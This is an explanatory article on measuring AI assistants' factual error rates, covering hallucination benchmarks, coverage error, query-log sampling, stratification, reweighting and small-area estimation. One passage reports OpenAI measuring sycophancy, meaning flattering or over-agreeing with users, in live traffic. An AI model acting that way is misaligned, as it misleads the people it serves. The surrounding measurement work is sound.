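When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. The best net score (right minus wrong) was 4.8, for Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus. It got 36% of the questions right, so it got about 31% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 got slightly more right, at 39%, but got about 49% wrong.

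On the current version, 1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, each with a different amount of reasoning before it answers. The hallucination rate here is the number of wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, comes next at 8%, presumably because it declines most of what it cannot answer.

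Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1 in October. It removed saturated questions, which nearly all good models answer correctly, and questions it had made public. It also added new questions and revised ambiguous or mistaken ones. Most models scored lower on the new version. On its leaderboard, the company attributes this to the changed questions rather than to any decline in the models.

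Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 200 wrong and declines 100. The tester then removes 300 saturated questions, all of which the model had answered correctly.

| Result | 1,000 original questions | 700 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 57% |
| Wrong | 20% | 29% |
| Declined | 10% | 14% |
| Net score | 50 | 29 |

The model's replies haven't changed, but its measured error rate has risen by almost 9 points. The coverage error formula gives the same rise if we treat the original test as the target population: 0.3 × (28.6% − 0%) = 8.6 points. Removing the easy questions helps the test rank strong models, but it also makes the test a less accurate guide to how often they fail.

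Version 1.1 appears to be harder, so the rise in the top net score from 4.8 to 67 in about a year probably understates the progress on the original questions. Leaked questions do not seem to explain the high scores. Leaks would tend to raise scores on the public questions, but across 86 models, net scores on the public questions of version 1.1 were on average 0.2 points lower than on its private ones.

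### Entities from real conversations

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues built the frame for WildHallucinations from what people had typed in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between users and chatbots. They used language models to pick out proper names from English messages, then removed names with more than one meaning. This left 7,919 entities, ranging from Nigeria and Crohn's disease to an Indian driving school and a podcast about dentistry. Of these, 52% had no Wikipedia page among their sources.

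The researchers asked 15 models to write a paragraph about each entity, which produced 118,785 replies. An automatic checker split each reply into short factual statements and compared them with web pages collected in advance. One measure was the average share of statements per reply that the pages supported, excluding refusals. Under a stricter measure, a reply passed only if the pages supported every statement, and a refusal counted as a failure.

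On 5,891 entities that none of the five leading models declined to describe, the pages supported 95% of GPT-4o's statements, but they supported every statement in only 40% of its replies. GPT-4o made about 27 statements per reply, so even a low error rate per statement left most replies with at least one apparent mistake.

The more lenient measure also has a coverage problem, because each model's average includes only the entities it described. Claude 3 Haiku answered for 73% of the entities and came first, with 93.4% of its statements supported, compared with 92.3% for GPT-4o. On the shared set of 5,891 entities, GPT-4o led by 95.1% to 93.7%, so Haiku's original lead came from declining to describe the harder entities.

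Zhao and colleagues compared entities with and without Wikipedia pages for eight models, using the strict measure. All eight did worse on entities without a page, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the largest drops. Two models that searched the web also did worse on these entities. The paper plots the gaps but does not give their size. When the researchers grouped entities by the perplexity of their names, models without search did much worse on the rarer ones, while models with search were less affected.

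The Wikipedia gap reflects more than errors, however. The strict measure counts refusals as failures, so a model that more often declined to describe obscure entities would also show a drop. The checker may also have widened the gap. In a manual review of 50 entities, between 19% and 27% of the statements the checker had marked as unsupported were not real mistakes. If these false alarms are more common where fewer pages are available, the test would overstate the gap.

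The most obscure entities are missing even from this test. Zhao and colleagues took the first ten Google results for each name, discarded pages that failed to load or required a login or payment, and dropped every entity that had no pages left. Some of these entities may have been documented only on sites that require a login, and others nowhere online. They do not report how many entities they dropped, so W is unknown for their frame. The error rate on the dropped entities is also unknown, so neither part of the coverage error can be calculated.

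### Obscure facts and invented ones

Later work has compared models' answers about real but obscure subjects with their answers about subjects that do not exist. In a side experiment to HalluHard, Fan and colleagues gave several models 350 short questions. Some were about research papers with fewer than 50 citations or works by lesser-known artists in local galleries. Others used the same wording but named papers and artworks that the researchers had made up. The models tended to decline the questions about made-up items and to give false answers about the obscure real ones.

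Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure real name leaves just enough trace in the training data to make a guess worthwhile, while a made-up name leaves none. They did not test this explanation directly, but results from HalluLens fit it. In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues asked models about non-existent species and medicines, whose names recombined parts of real ones, and about non-existent businesses, events and products, whose names language models had invented. GPT-4o treated 66% of the recombined names as real but only 19% of the invented ones. Llama 3.1 405B, which declines to answer far more often, did so for 11% and 2%. The two sets of names also cover different subjects, so familiar fragments may not fully explain the gap.

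Questions about invented things appeal to testers because any description of the thing is wrong, so no reference answer is needed. But they would be a poor substitute for queries in the hypothetical assistant's undocumented stratum. A family firm with no website is real, and its name may resemble hundreds of others in the training data. If models guess more readily about such a firm than about an obviously unfamiliar name, a test with made-up names would understate the error rate on undocumented queries.

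## How can a test be sampled from what users ask?

A company that runs an assistant has a log of what its users typed, so it can give every query a known chance of entering the test. None of the tests described so far does this. The survey methods for doing it are well established and need little mathematics. The harder problems are deciding which parts of the log to use and knowing what the log lacks.

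### From a query log to an error rate

The tester first chooses a period to sample from and a unit to count. A single week in July would contain few questions about school term dates, so it is safer to use a whole year, or days picked at random from it. The unit could be a message, or a question with all its rephrasings. If someone asks for a village bus timetable, gets a wrong answer, then rephrases the question twice and gets wrong answers both times, that counts as three errors when the unit is a message but one when it is a question.

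The log also contains requests for poems, code and advice, so the tester needs to filter for factual questions. If the log has millions of queries, the filter has to be automatic, and it will reject some factual questions by mistake. The tester can allow for this by drawing a small random sample of the rejected queries too.

The next step is to protect private data. Dropping every query that contains a private person's name is the simplest method, but it could bias the error rate, because such names are probably more common in questions about a local tradesman than in questions about France. If this rule removed 10% of the invented assistant's densely and moderately documented queries and half of the others, the error rate among the remaining queries would be 8.5% instead of 10.8%. Replacing names with placeholders keeps the query in the sample but may make it unanswerable. A few authorised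 staff could instead grade the original queries.

The tester then draws queries at random and grades the replies. Queries can have different chances of selection as long as the tester knows each chance. Let πᵢ be the chance of selecting query i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the reply is wrong and 0 if it is not. If the sampling frame holds N queries, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator of the error rate is

estimated error rate = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

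where the sum covers the sampled queries. A query with a 1 in 500 chance of selection therefore counts as 500 queries. The estimator is unbiased because query i enters the sum with probability πᵢ and then adds yᵢ/πᵢ, so its average contribution over all possible samples is πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ. The weights cannot make up for queries that had no chance of selection, so any coverage error remains.

Questions can end up with unequal chances of being selected by accident. If a tester picks conversations at random and then one question from each, a question that is the only one in its conversation is ten times as likely to be selected as each question in a conversation of ten. Without weights, short conversations would have too much influence on the result.

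### Dividing 1,000 labels among the strata

Suppose the tester of the invented assistant can afford 1,000 labels, meaning 1,000 graded replies. In a simple random sample, every query has the same chance of selection. The standard error, which measures how far estimates typically fall from the true value by chance, is then

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.108 × 0.892/1,000) = 0.98 percentage points

About 95% of such samples would give an estimate within two standard errors of the truth, or between 8.8% and 12.8%.

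The tester can reduce the standard error by sampling each stratum separately. If stratum h has a share wₕ of the queries, an error rate pₕ and nₕ labels, the standard error of the weighted overall rate is

√(Σ wₕ²pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ)

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the labels as it has of the queries, here 600, 250, 100 and 50 labels. The standard error falls to 0.86 points because the sample can no longer contain too many or too few queries from a stratum by chance.

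Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, minimises the standard error for a fixed number of labels by making nₕ proportional to wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)). A stratum gets more labels if it is larger or if its error rate is closer to 50%, where individual results vary most.

| Stratum | wₕ | √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) | Product | Proportional labels | Neyman labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densely documented | 0.60 | 0.171 | 0.102 | 600 | 410 |
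| Moderately documented | 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.075 | 250 | 301 |
| Sparsely documented | 0.10 | 0.477 | 0.048 | 100 | 191 |
| Undocumented online | 0.05 | 0.490 | 0.024 | 50 | 98 |

The standard error is now 0.79 points. A simple random sample would need about 1,550 labels to match it.

The weights matter more here because the sample deliberately contains a larger share of hard questions than the log does. Suppose the log holds a million factual queries and the tester finds 12, 30, 67 and 59 wrong answers in the four strata. The unweighted error rate is 168/1,000, or 16.8%. But each label in the densely documented stratum represents 600,000/410 = 1,463 queries, while each label in the other three represents 831, 524 and 510 respectively.

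(12 × 1,463 + 30 × 831 + 67 × 524 + 59 × 510)/1,000,000 = 10.8%

Neyman allocation depends on the error rates the tester is trying to find, so the tester has to use guesses or a small pilot study. Bad guesses need not do much harm. Even equal allocation, with 250 labels for each stratum, would give an overall standard error of 0.87 points, almost the same as proportional allocation. It would also reduce the standard error for the undocumented stratum's own error rate from 6.9 points to 3.1.

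The tester must also sort queries into strata before choosing which replies to grade. Sorting a million queries may be impractical, but the tester could draw 20,000 at random, sort those automatically, and pick the 1,000 to grade from them. Each stratum's share of queries would then be an estimate too, but this would raise the standard error only from 0.79 to 0.80 points.

Poor sorting reduces precision more. With just two strata, well documented and poorly documented, and proportional allocation, the standard error would be 0.88 points if every query were sorted correctly. With the weak proxy described earlier, which identifies only 60 of every 150 poorly documented queries, it would be 0.97 points, barely better than with no strata.

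### When rare facts cost more to check

Checking an answer about France takes a moment, but checking one about an undocumented subject may require a phone call to someone who knows. If a label in stratum h costs cₕ, the most efficient allocation makes nₕ proportional to wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)/cₕ). Quadrupling the cost per label in one stratum therefore halves its sample size relative to the other strata.

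Suppose labeling a query takes 3 minutes in the densely and moderately documented strata, 12 minutes in the sparsely documented one and 48 minutes in the undocumented one. The 1,000 labels of the Neyman allocation would take about 152 hours, including 78 hours for the 98 undocumented queries. Other allocations would give a more precise estimate in the same 152 hours.

| Allocation | Dense | Moderate | Sparse | Undocumented | Total labels | Standard error |
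|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman, ignoring cost | 410 | 301 | 191 | 98 | 1,000 | 0.79 |
| Proportional | 891 | 371 | 148 | 74 | 1,484 | 0.71 |
| Adjusted for cost | 840 | 616 | 196 | 50 | 1,702 | 0.67 |

When costs differ this much, even proportional allocation does better than a Neyman allocation that ignores costs. But the cost-adjusted plan is best only for estimating the overall error rate. Fifty labels give only a rough estimate for the undocumented stratum, so a tester interested in that stratum needs more.

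Dropping the stratum would save the 40 hours that those 50 labels take, but it would bring back the coverage error of 2.6 points, almost four times the standard error that the tester worked to reduce.

### OpenAI's measurements on ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the models' safety and abilities, includes error rates on prompts that the company describes as representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models could search the web. A grading model, also with web access, checked their responses for minor and major factual errors. People who independently assessed claims the grader had extracted agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

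| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Neither percentage is the share of responses with any error. The share of responses with a major error leaves out those with only minor errors. OpenAI's figures imply that gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per response, and so about one wrong claim for every three responses. The older o3 made slightly more than one wrong claim per response.

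On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking got 40% of questions wrong and o3 got 46% wrong. The newer model's error rate was only 13% lower, compared with 65% lower for claims on the ChatGPT prompts. The two tests differ in web access, questions and units, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters most. But anyone who judged the new model by SimpleQA alone would have expected a much smaller improvement for ChatGPT's users.

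The card's section on hallucinations does not report how many prompts OpenAI used, how it drew them, or what languages they were in. Readers therefore cannot calculate a standard error or check whether the prompts are representative.

OpenAI repeated the measurement for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. According to the website Aigazine, GPT-5.2 Thinking made errors in 0.8% of claims, and 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. The site reports 1.1% and 7.3% for the older gpt-5-thinking, whereas OpenAI had published 4.5% and 4.8% for that model in August. If the site reported the figures correctly, the same model's error rate fell by three quarters per claim but rose by half per response. This suggests that OpenAI changed the prompts, the grader or the model's settings, so it would be unwise to read the two sets of results as a trend.

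### Real prompts chosen because they are hard

Some later OpenAI cards use real conversations but select the difficult ones. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for the August versions of that model, has three sets of prompts. One represents conversations that rely heavily on facts, another contains conversations in which users flagged an error, and the third has difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. But OpenAI warns that the results do not show how common errors are in ordinary use.

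In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported factual errors only for conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI expects error rates in these conversations to be much higher than in normal use. Flagged conversations may also misrepresent which facts cause errors, because users can only flag mistakes they notice. Suppose the invented assistant's users flagged one in ten errors about densely and moderately documented matters, but only one in a hundred errors about sparsely documented and undocumented matters. The second group would then account for 13% of flagged errors, although it accounts for 60% of all errors.

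Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the hallucination rate for Astra in OpenAI's launch announcement changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours and was back at 4.2% the next day. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and set-ups. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card does not give the number of test items. With 1,000 independent items, a rate of 4.2% would have a standard error of 0.6 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain a change of 2.2 points. With 100 items, it would be 2 points, and chance could easily explain the change.

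OpenAI's Production Benchmarks are easy to confuse with its measurements on representative prompts. They test whether a model produces disallowed content, such as help with violence, not whether it is factually accurate. The test conversations resemble real ones, but OpenAI built the set around cases that its models did not yet handle well, and it says the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". In the August card, GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable responses in 76.5% of the test conversations about gore, but this does not mean that ChatGPT breaks the rules in almost a quarter of real conversations about it.

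For some other behaviours, OpenAI has compared fixed tests with live traffic. In an early trial of gpt-5-main, it took a random sample of responses to real users and measured sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. A fixed test had shown a similar drop of 64%.

In simulated conversations designed to be difficult, GPT-5.6 Sol handled self-harm acceptably in 90.1% of responses, down from 96.7% for the previous model. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses during its trials with real users. A random sample of live responses, graded for factual errors, would come much closer to the survey design than any set of difficult prompts.

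### Tests built from public chat logs

Researchers outside the companies depend on published conversations. One collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains a million conversations that people had with chatbots on a public website between April and August 2023. For *FactBench*, Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started with the opening prompts of the English conversations in this collection and kept 1,000, about one in 300.

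| Selection step | Prompts left |
|---|---|
| Remove duplicates and clean the data | 294,333 |
| Remove prompts that fit no cluster of similar prompts | 151,631 |
| Keep prompts whose answers a web search could verify | about 70,000 |
| Keep clear prompts of general interest | about 4,200 |
| Keep prompts that led to the most errors | 1,000 |

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues removed the 142,702 prompts (48.5% of the total) that fit no cluster, to exclude overly specific, niche requests. The removed prompts probably included many about sparsely documented or undocumented matters. Removing duplicates also discarded information about how often people asked the same thing.

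To choose the final prompts, the researchers scored the responses in the log with the formula

hallucination score = (U + 0.5D)/√V

where V is the number of verifiable statements in a response, U the number that the evidence contradicts or fails to support, and D the number that the grader could not decide. A response with 25 verifiable statements, 3 unsupported and 4 undecided, scores (3 + 2)/5 = 1. A response four times as long with the same proportions scores 2, so the selection favours prompts that lead to long answers. FactBench is useful for finding prompts that cause errors, but not for estimating how common errors are.

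*HaluEval-Wild* also selects for difficulty. It takes real users' queries from the ShareGPT collection and uses a model called Alpaca to filter for challenging ones.

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, came closer to a representative sample. To build their test, AuthenHallu, they grouped queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M by topic and took 400 conversations in proportion to each group's size, without selecting for errors. Human annotators then judged the replies.

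However, the researchers took the conversations nearest the centre of each group instead of drawing at random, so unusual queries had no chance of selection. They had also kept only English conversations with exactly two questions and two replies, and removed every conversation in which the publishers had blanked out a name or other private detail, about 26% of the original collection.

Ren and colleagues found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies (31.4%). Of these, 157 contradicted known facts, or 19.6% of all replies. The other 94 contradicted the user's request, for example by ignoring it, or the conversation itself. The models date from 2023, so neither percentage describes current assistants.

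The results also show that the choice of unit matters, because a second reply from the same conversation adds less information than a reply from a new one. The 251 faulty replies came from only 163 conversations, 88 of which had two each. If errors were independent, about 212 conversations would have had at least one faulty reply. If the 400 conversations had been a random sample, their 800 replies would have given only as much information as about 510 independent ones, and the standard error would have been 2.1 points rather than 1.6.

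### The same question from different users

A tester who has drawn queries from a log can grade the replies that users received or put the queries to a model again. Rerunning the queries lets the tester try a new model on old questions, but the answers may differ from those users would get. This is because chat services can draw on a user's earlier conversations or search history, while most tests ask each question without any other context.

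Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) measured this difference in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and returned the answers. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any user's history. Tesla appeared in 93% of these replies to a request for company recommendations, but in only 35% of the answers from users' accounts.

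Personal recommendations may be an improvement because people's tastes differ, but answers to factual questions varied too. For one multiple-choice question about medicine, the models gave all four possible answers across the users' accounts. The study had only two such questions, which the researchers chose because the models' answers already varied, so it cannot show how often personalisation causes errors. The chat services may also differ from direct access to the models in other ways, such as hidden instructions.

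Wang and colleagues then simulated users on 514 multiple-choice questions by adding conversations from a public log before each question. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten attempts without the added conversations. Gemini did so on 25%. To estimate what users experience, a tester should therefore grade the original replies where possible, or repeat the queries with each user's history and settings.

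### What query logs leave out

A complete log is a perfect sampling frame for the queries that one assistant received, but a poor one for testing how the assistant would do on everything people would like to know. Wang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey, published in June 2025, in which 34% of US adults said they had used ChatGPT. That share is now out of date, but the people who still don't use an assistant may want to know different things from those who do.

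Even a company's own log may cover only some of its users. OpenAI's published measurements for GPT-5 cover ChatGPT with web search, but developers also build its models into other products, and OpenAI notes that many queries from those products do not use search. A log that includes only people who agreed to share their conversations may lack sensitive questions and may exclude business accounts.

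A test can leave out languages at several stages. FactBench and AuthenHallu used only English, and a company may have no one who can check answers in a language with few speakers. The log may also understate demand for a language, because someone who gets poor answers in Welsh may switch to English or stop asking.

People may also avoid particular subjects because they expect bad answers. Suppose that for every 1,000 queries the invented assistant receives, its users hold back another 50 sparsely documented questions and 50 undocumented ones. At the usual error rates of 35% and 60%, these would add 17.5 and 30 wrong answers. The error rate on everything users wanted to ask would be 155.5/1,100, or 14.1%, but a perfect sample from the log would give 10.8%. The missing questions can only come from outside the log, for example from volunteers who write down everything they wanted to know during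 a week, whether or not they asked an assistant.

If the assistant improves, people may begin to ask it more obscure questions, and the measured error rate can then rise. Suppose the error rate falls by a fifth in every stratum, to 2.4%, 8%, 28% and 48%. Users notice and ask more of these questions, so the strata's shares of queries change from 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% to 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%.

0.50 × 2.4% + 0.25 × 8% + 0.15 × 28% + 0.10 × 48% = 12.2%

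The assistant has improved on every kind of question, but its overall error rate has risen. With the old mix of queries, the rate would have been 8.6%.

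## Can reweighting repair an unrepresentative test?

Most testers have no access to a company's query log and work with a ready-made set of questions. If they know what share of real queries falls in each stratum, they can weight each stratum's results by that share. This method is called post-stratification because the weighting happens after sampling. It takes almost no extra work, but it corrects only for differences between strata, and it can't account for a stratum that has no questions in the test.

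### Weighting each stratum by its share

Suppose someone tests the invented assistant with 1,000 questions, mostly about well-documented matters.

| Stratum | Questions | Share of test | Share of queries | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densely documented | 800 | 80% | 60% | 3% |
| Moderately documented | 150 | 15% | 25% | 10% |
| Sparsely documented | 50 | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| Undocumented online | 0 | 0% | 5% | 60%, but not measured |

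On average, the assistant gets 56.5 of the 1,000 questions wrong, so the test reports an error rate of 5.65%, about half the true rate of 10.8%. Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Averages*, give a formula for this kind of bias. If stratum h makes up a share tₕ of the test and wₕ of real queries, and has an error rate pₕ, then

bias = Σ (tₕ − wₕ)pₕ

0.20 × 3% − 0.10 × 10% − 0.05 × 35% − 0.05 × 60% = −5.15 percentage points

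The empty stratum accounts for 3 of these points. The other 2.15 come from the wrong proportions among the three filled strata, which post-stratification can correct. It replaces each stratum's share of the test with its share of queries. The filled strata receive 95% of queries, so the estimate is

(0.60 × 3% + 0.25 × 10% + 0.10 × 35%)/0.95 = 7.8%/0.95 = 8.2%

This closes half of the gap to the true rate but makes the estimate less precise. The 50 sparsely documented questions now carry 10.5% of the weight instead of 5%, so chance results on those few questions affect the estimate more. The standard error rises from 0.69 to 1.03 points.

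The tester needs to know what share of real queries falls into each stratum. These shares are easier to get than error rates because queries can be sorted without grading any replies. A company could publish the shares without releasing any conversations, though it would have to keep them up to date.

### Bounds for an empty stratum

Dividing by 0.95 amounts to assuming that undocumented queries have the same error rate as the other strata's average, 8.2%. The test provides no evidence for that. With no assumption about that stratum, the overall rate has these bounds:

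lower bound: 7.8% + 0.05 × 0% = 7.8%

upper bound: 7.8% + 0.05 × 100% = 12.8%

The true rate of 10.8% lies between them. Chance variation in the other strata adds uncertainty, and allowing two standard errors on each side widens the range to about 5.8% to 14.8%. A larger test with the same gap would narrow the range towards 7.8% to 12.8%, but could not narrow it beyond that.

A tester can narrow the bounds by assuming more. If the assistant errs at least as often on undocumented matters as on sparsely documented ones, the lower bound rises to 9.6%. This assumption fits the trend in the other strata, but it would be false for an assistant that recognised undocumented questions and mostly declined them. If such an assistant erred on 10% of those questions, its overall error rate would be 8.3%, below the new lower bound.

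Collecting some data would be safer. Grading replies to 50 randomly chosen undocumented queries would estimate that stratum's error rate with a standard error of 6.9 points. Since the stratum has only 5% of the weight, the overall rate would have a standard error of about 0.35 points if the other strata's rates were exact. The 5-point gap between the bounds would shrink to a range of about 1.4 points.

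### When the tested questions are not typical

Post-stratification works if the tested questions in each stratum have the same error rate, on average, as the untested ones. The calculation above met this condition by construction. Real tests often don't meet it, because the rules that make some strata too small also influence which questions enter each stratum.

Suppose the tester accepts only questions whose answers appear on two independent websites, as SimpleQA did. Two in five of the assistant's sparsely documented queries meet this rule. The error rate is 20% on those queries and 45% on the rest, so the overall rate is 35%, but the test measures 20%. Another tester keeps only questions that an older model got wrong, which raises the error rate in every stratum.

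| | Typical questions | Two-website rule | Questions an older model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densely documented | 3% | 3% | 25% |
| Moderately documented | 10% | 10% | 35% |
| Sparsely documented | 35% | 20% | 60% |
| Unweighted error rate | 5.65% | 4.9% | 28.3% |
| Post-stratified error rate | 8.2% | 6.6% | 31.3% |
| Bounds | 7.8–12.8% | 6.3–11.3% | 29.8–34.8% |

The two-website rule makes the post-stratified estimate too low, although the bounds still happen to contain 10.8%. With the difficult questions, reweighting moves the estimate further from the truth, and the bounds no longer contain it. The bounds allow for the unknown error rate in the empty stratum, but they are calculated as if the other strata's results were correct.

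The condition is more plausible when the tester knows which questions are missing. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite test questions in the styles of 1,200 imagined people, such as an elderly fan of soap operas. They then dropped rewrites that had lost information needed to answer the question. Harder questions may be more likely to fail this check, so the remaining questions could be too easy.

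To correct for this, they sorted the original questions into ten difficulty strata by average score across the ten models they tested, then weighted each stratum by its share of the original test. They knew these shares exactly because they had every original question and its scores. Even so, the lost questions could differ from the remaining ones in ways average difficulty does not capture.

Their results also suggest weighting by writing style, which most testers ignore. Models generally did worse on the rewritten questions than on versions in standard American English, and they did worst on simpler, more hesitant styles. If real users write less formally than test authors, weighting by documentation alone would not correct the resulting bias.

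Pollsters have long faced this problem because many surveys use volunteers who sign up online. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) compared methods of reweighting such surveys against reliable benchmarks. Even the best method removed only about 30% of the bias. The choice of variables mattered more than the statistical method, and adding political variables to age, education and other basic demographics cut the average bias by a further 1.4 points. For a factuality test, useful variables would affect both a question's chance of inclusion and the model's chance of error. One example is the number of websites with the answer.

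### Strata from a document collection

Klearman and colleagues at the data company Scale AI developed strata for testing retrieval systems. Their blog post about the work, *Coverage Not Averages* (Klearman, Revutchi and Garg, 2026), describes a customer's system that they had tuned until it did very well on a test built with that customer. When people began to use the system, their queries differed from those in the test.

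Their method derives the strata from the documents. A language model lists the people, places and concepts in each document, and an algorithm links related ones and divides them into clusters. In NFCorpus, a public test of about 3,600 medical documents and 323 queries, this produced 326 clusters. Twenty-six of them held 17.3% of the documents, but only 1.1% of the queries concerned them. The cluster on immune cells had 122 documents and one query.

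The researchers wrote queries for clusters that had none, and the new queries were not always harder. Three retrieval methods scored 0.80 to 0.87 on cancer cell lines but 0.34 to 0.48 on statistical methods, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a system ranks relevant documents. A tester therefore cannot assume that a neglected topic has a high error rate.

The clusters seem too broad to guarantee that the tested queries are typical of the untested ones. For one retrieval method, the standard deviation of scores was 0.31 across all queries and 0.29 within clusters, so the clusters explained only about 12% of the variance. A cluster's share of documents is also weak evidence of how often users ask about it. Klearman and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each cluster's results separately when the real mix of queries is unknown.

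The choice of weights can change which system looks better. The researchers compared two retrieval models on 1,000 resampled versions of the test. OpenAI's model beat Cohere's in 32% of them when every query had equal weight, but in 63% when every cluster had equal weight.

### Raking to separate totals

Post-stratifying by several characteristics at once requires the share of queries in every combination of them. A tester may know only the separate totals, for instance that 15% of queries are poorly documented and 30% are in languages other than English, but not how many are both. Raking adjusts the weights until the test matches each set of totals. If tᵢⱼ is the share of test questions with documentation level i and language j, then

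weighted share = tᵢⱼ × aᵢ × bⱼ

To find the factors aᵢ and bⱼ, the tester scales the documentation groups to match their totals, then scales the language groups to match theirs, and repeats until both sets of totals match.

Suppose a different test includes some questions from all of the invented assistant's strata. The tester merges the strata into two groups, well documented (85% of queries) and poorly documented (15%). In the test, these groups make up 90% and 10%, and English makes up 80%. The tester multiplies the well-documented shares by 85/90 and the poorly documented shares by 15/10, then multiplies the English shares by 70/80 and the non-English shares by 30/20. One round of these adjustments is enough here.

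| Kind of query | Share of test | After raking | True share | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, well documented | 72% | 59.5% | 65% | 4% |
| English, poorly documented | 8% | 10.5% | 5% | 30% |
| Other languages, well documented | 18% | 25.5% | 20% | 8.5% |
| Other languages, poorly documented | 2% | 4.5% | 10% | 50% |
| Overall error rate | 7.8% | 9.9% | 10.8% | |

Raking removes about two thirds of the bias. The rest remains because raking preserves the test's association between language and documentation, which differs from the one in real use. Poorly documented questions are 10% of the test in both language groups, but in real use they are 7% of English queries and a third of non-English queries. This mismatch causes bias only because the gap in error rates between the two language groups changes with documentation. The gap is 4.5 points for well-documented queries and 20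 points for poorly documented ones.

### Predicting thin and empty cells

With four levels of documentation, 20 languages and ten topics, there are 800 combinations, or cells. A test of 1,000 questions would leave many of them empty. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP), which pollsters use to forecast results in single constituencies, predicts the error rate in each cell from the cell's characteristics and then weights the predictions. A simple version is

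log(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)) = xⱼβ + uⱼ, where uⱼ ~ N(0, σ²)

estimated error rate = (1/N) Σ Nⱼp̂ⱼ

Here pⱼ is the error rate in cell j and xⱼ lists the cell's characteristics. β holds the effects of those characteristics, which the model estimates from all cells together. The term uⱼ lets a cell depart from the general pattern, but the model pulls it towards zero if the cell has few questions. Nⱼ is the number of real queries in the cell, N is the total number of real queries, and p̂ⱼ is the cell's predicted error rate.

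MRP adds the assumption that the pattern among tested questions also holds among untested ones. The estimate for the invented assistant's empty stratum, undocumented queries, depends on this assumption. If we number the strata from 1 to 4 and fit a straight line to the log-odds of the first three error rates, the line predicts an error rate of 68% for the fourth. The overall estimate is then 7.8% + 0.05 × 68% = 11.2%, close to the true 10.8%. But the prediction would still be 68% if the assistant declined most undocumented questions and got only 10% wrong, because the calculation uses no data from that stratum.

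Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, tested MRP on a population whose true values they knew. Using US census survey records for 1.48 million Californians, they estimated the rate of public health insurance in each of 281 areas. Their biased samples had about 74,000 people, whose chance of selection depended partly on income. The models included age, race and sex but not income.

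| Selection bias in the sample | Typical error of MRP | 95% intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3.5 points | 78% |
| 6 points | 5.7 points | 38% |
| 19 points | 17.7 points | 0% |

Plain estimates from a random sample about a tenth as large had a typical error of 13.5 points, because the sample included only about 26 people per area. MRP was much more accurate under mild or moderate selection bias but less accurate under extreme bias. Its intervals were also far too narrow, so an analyst without the true values would have had no warning of the errors.

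### Borrowing strength between strata

Even a perfectly random sample gives poor estimates for strata with few questions. Survey statisticians call the methods for this problem small area estimation, because they often need figures for small places. The Fay–Herriot model, which Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979 to estimate incomes in such places, works with one estimate per stratum instead of individual answers:

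zᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ ~ N(0, dᵢ)

θᵢ = xᵢβ + vᵢ, where vᵢ ~ N(0, σ²)

The stratum's measured error rate zᵢ equals its true rate θᵢ plus sampling error with variance dᵢ. The true rate equals a regression prediction xᵢβ plus the stratum's own deviation vᵢ. The best estimate is a compromise:

γᵢzᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)xᵢβ, where γᵢ = σ²/(σ² + dᵢ)

Suppose the assistant gets 20 of 50 sparsely documented questions wrong (40%), while a regression on other strata predicts 28%. The sampling variance is 0.4 × 0.6/50 = 0.0048. If true rates typically deviate from the regression by 5 points, σ² is 0.0025 and γ is 0.34. The estimate is 0.34 × 40% + 0.66 × 28% = 32%. With 500 questions and the same 40% wrong, γ would be 0.84 and the estimate would be 38%.

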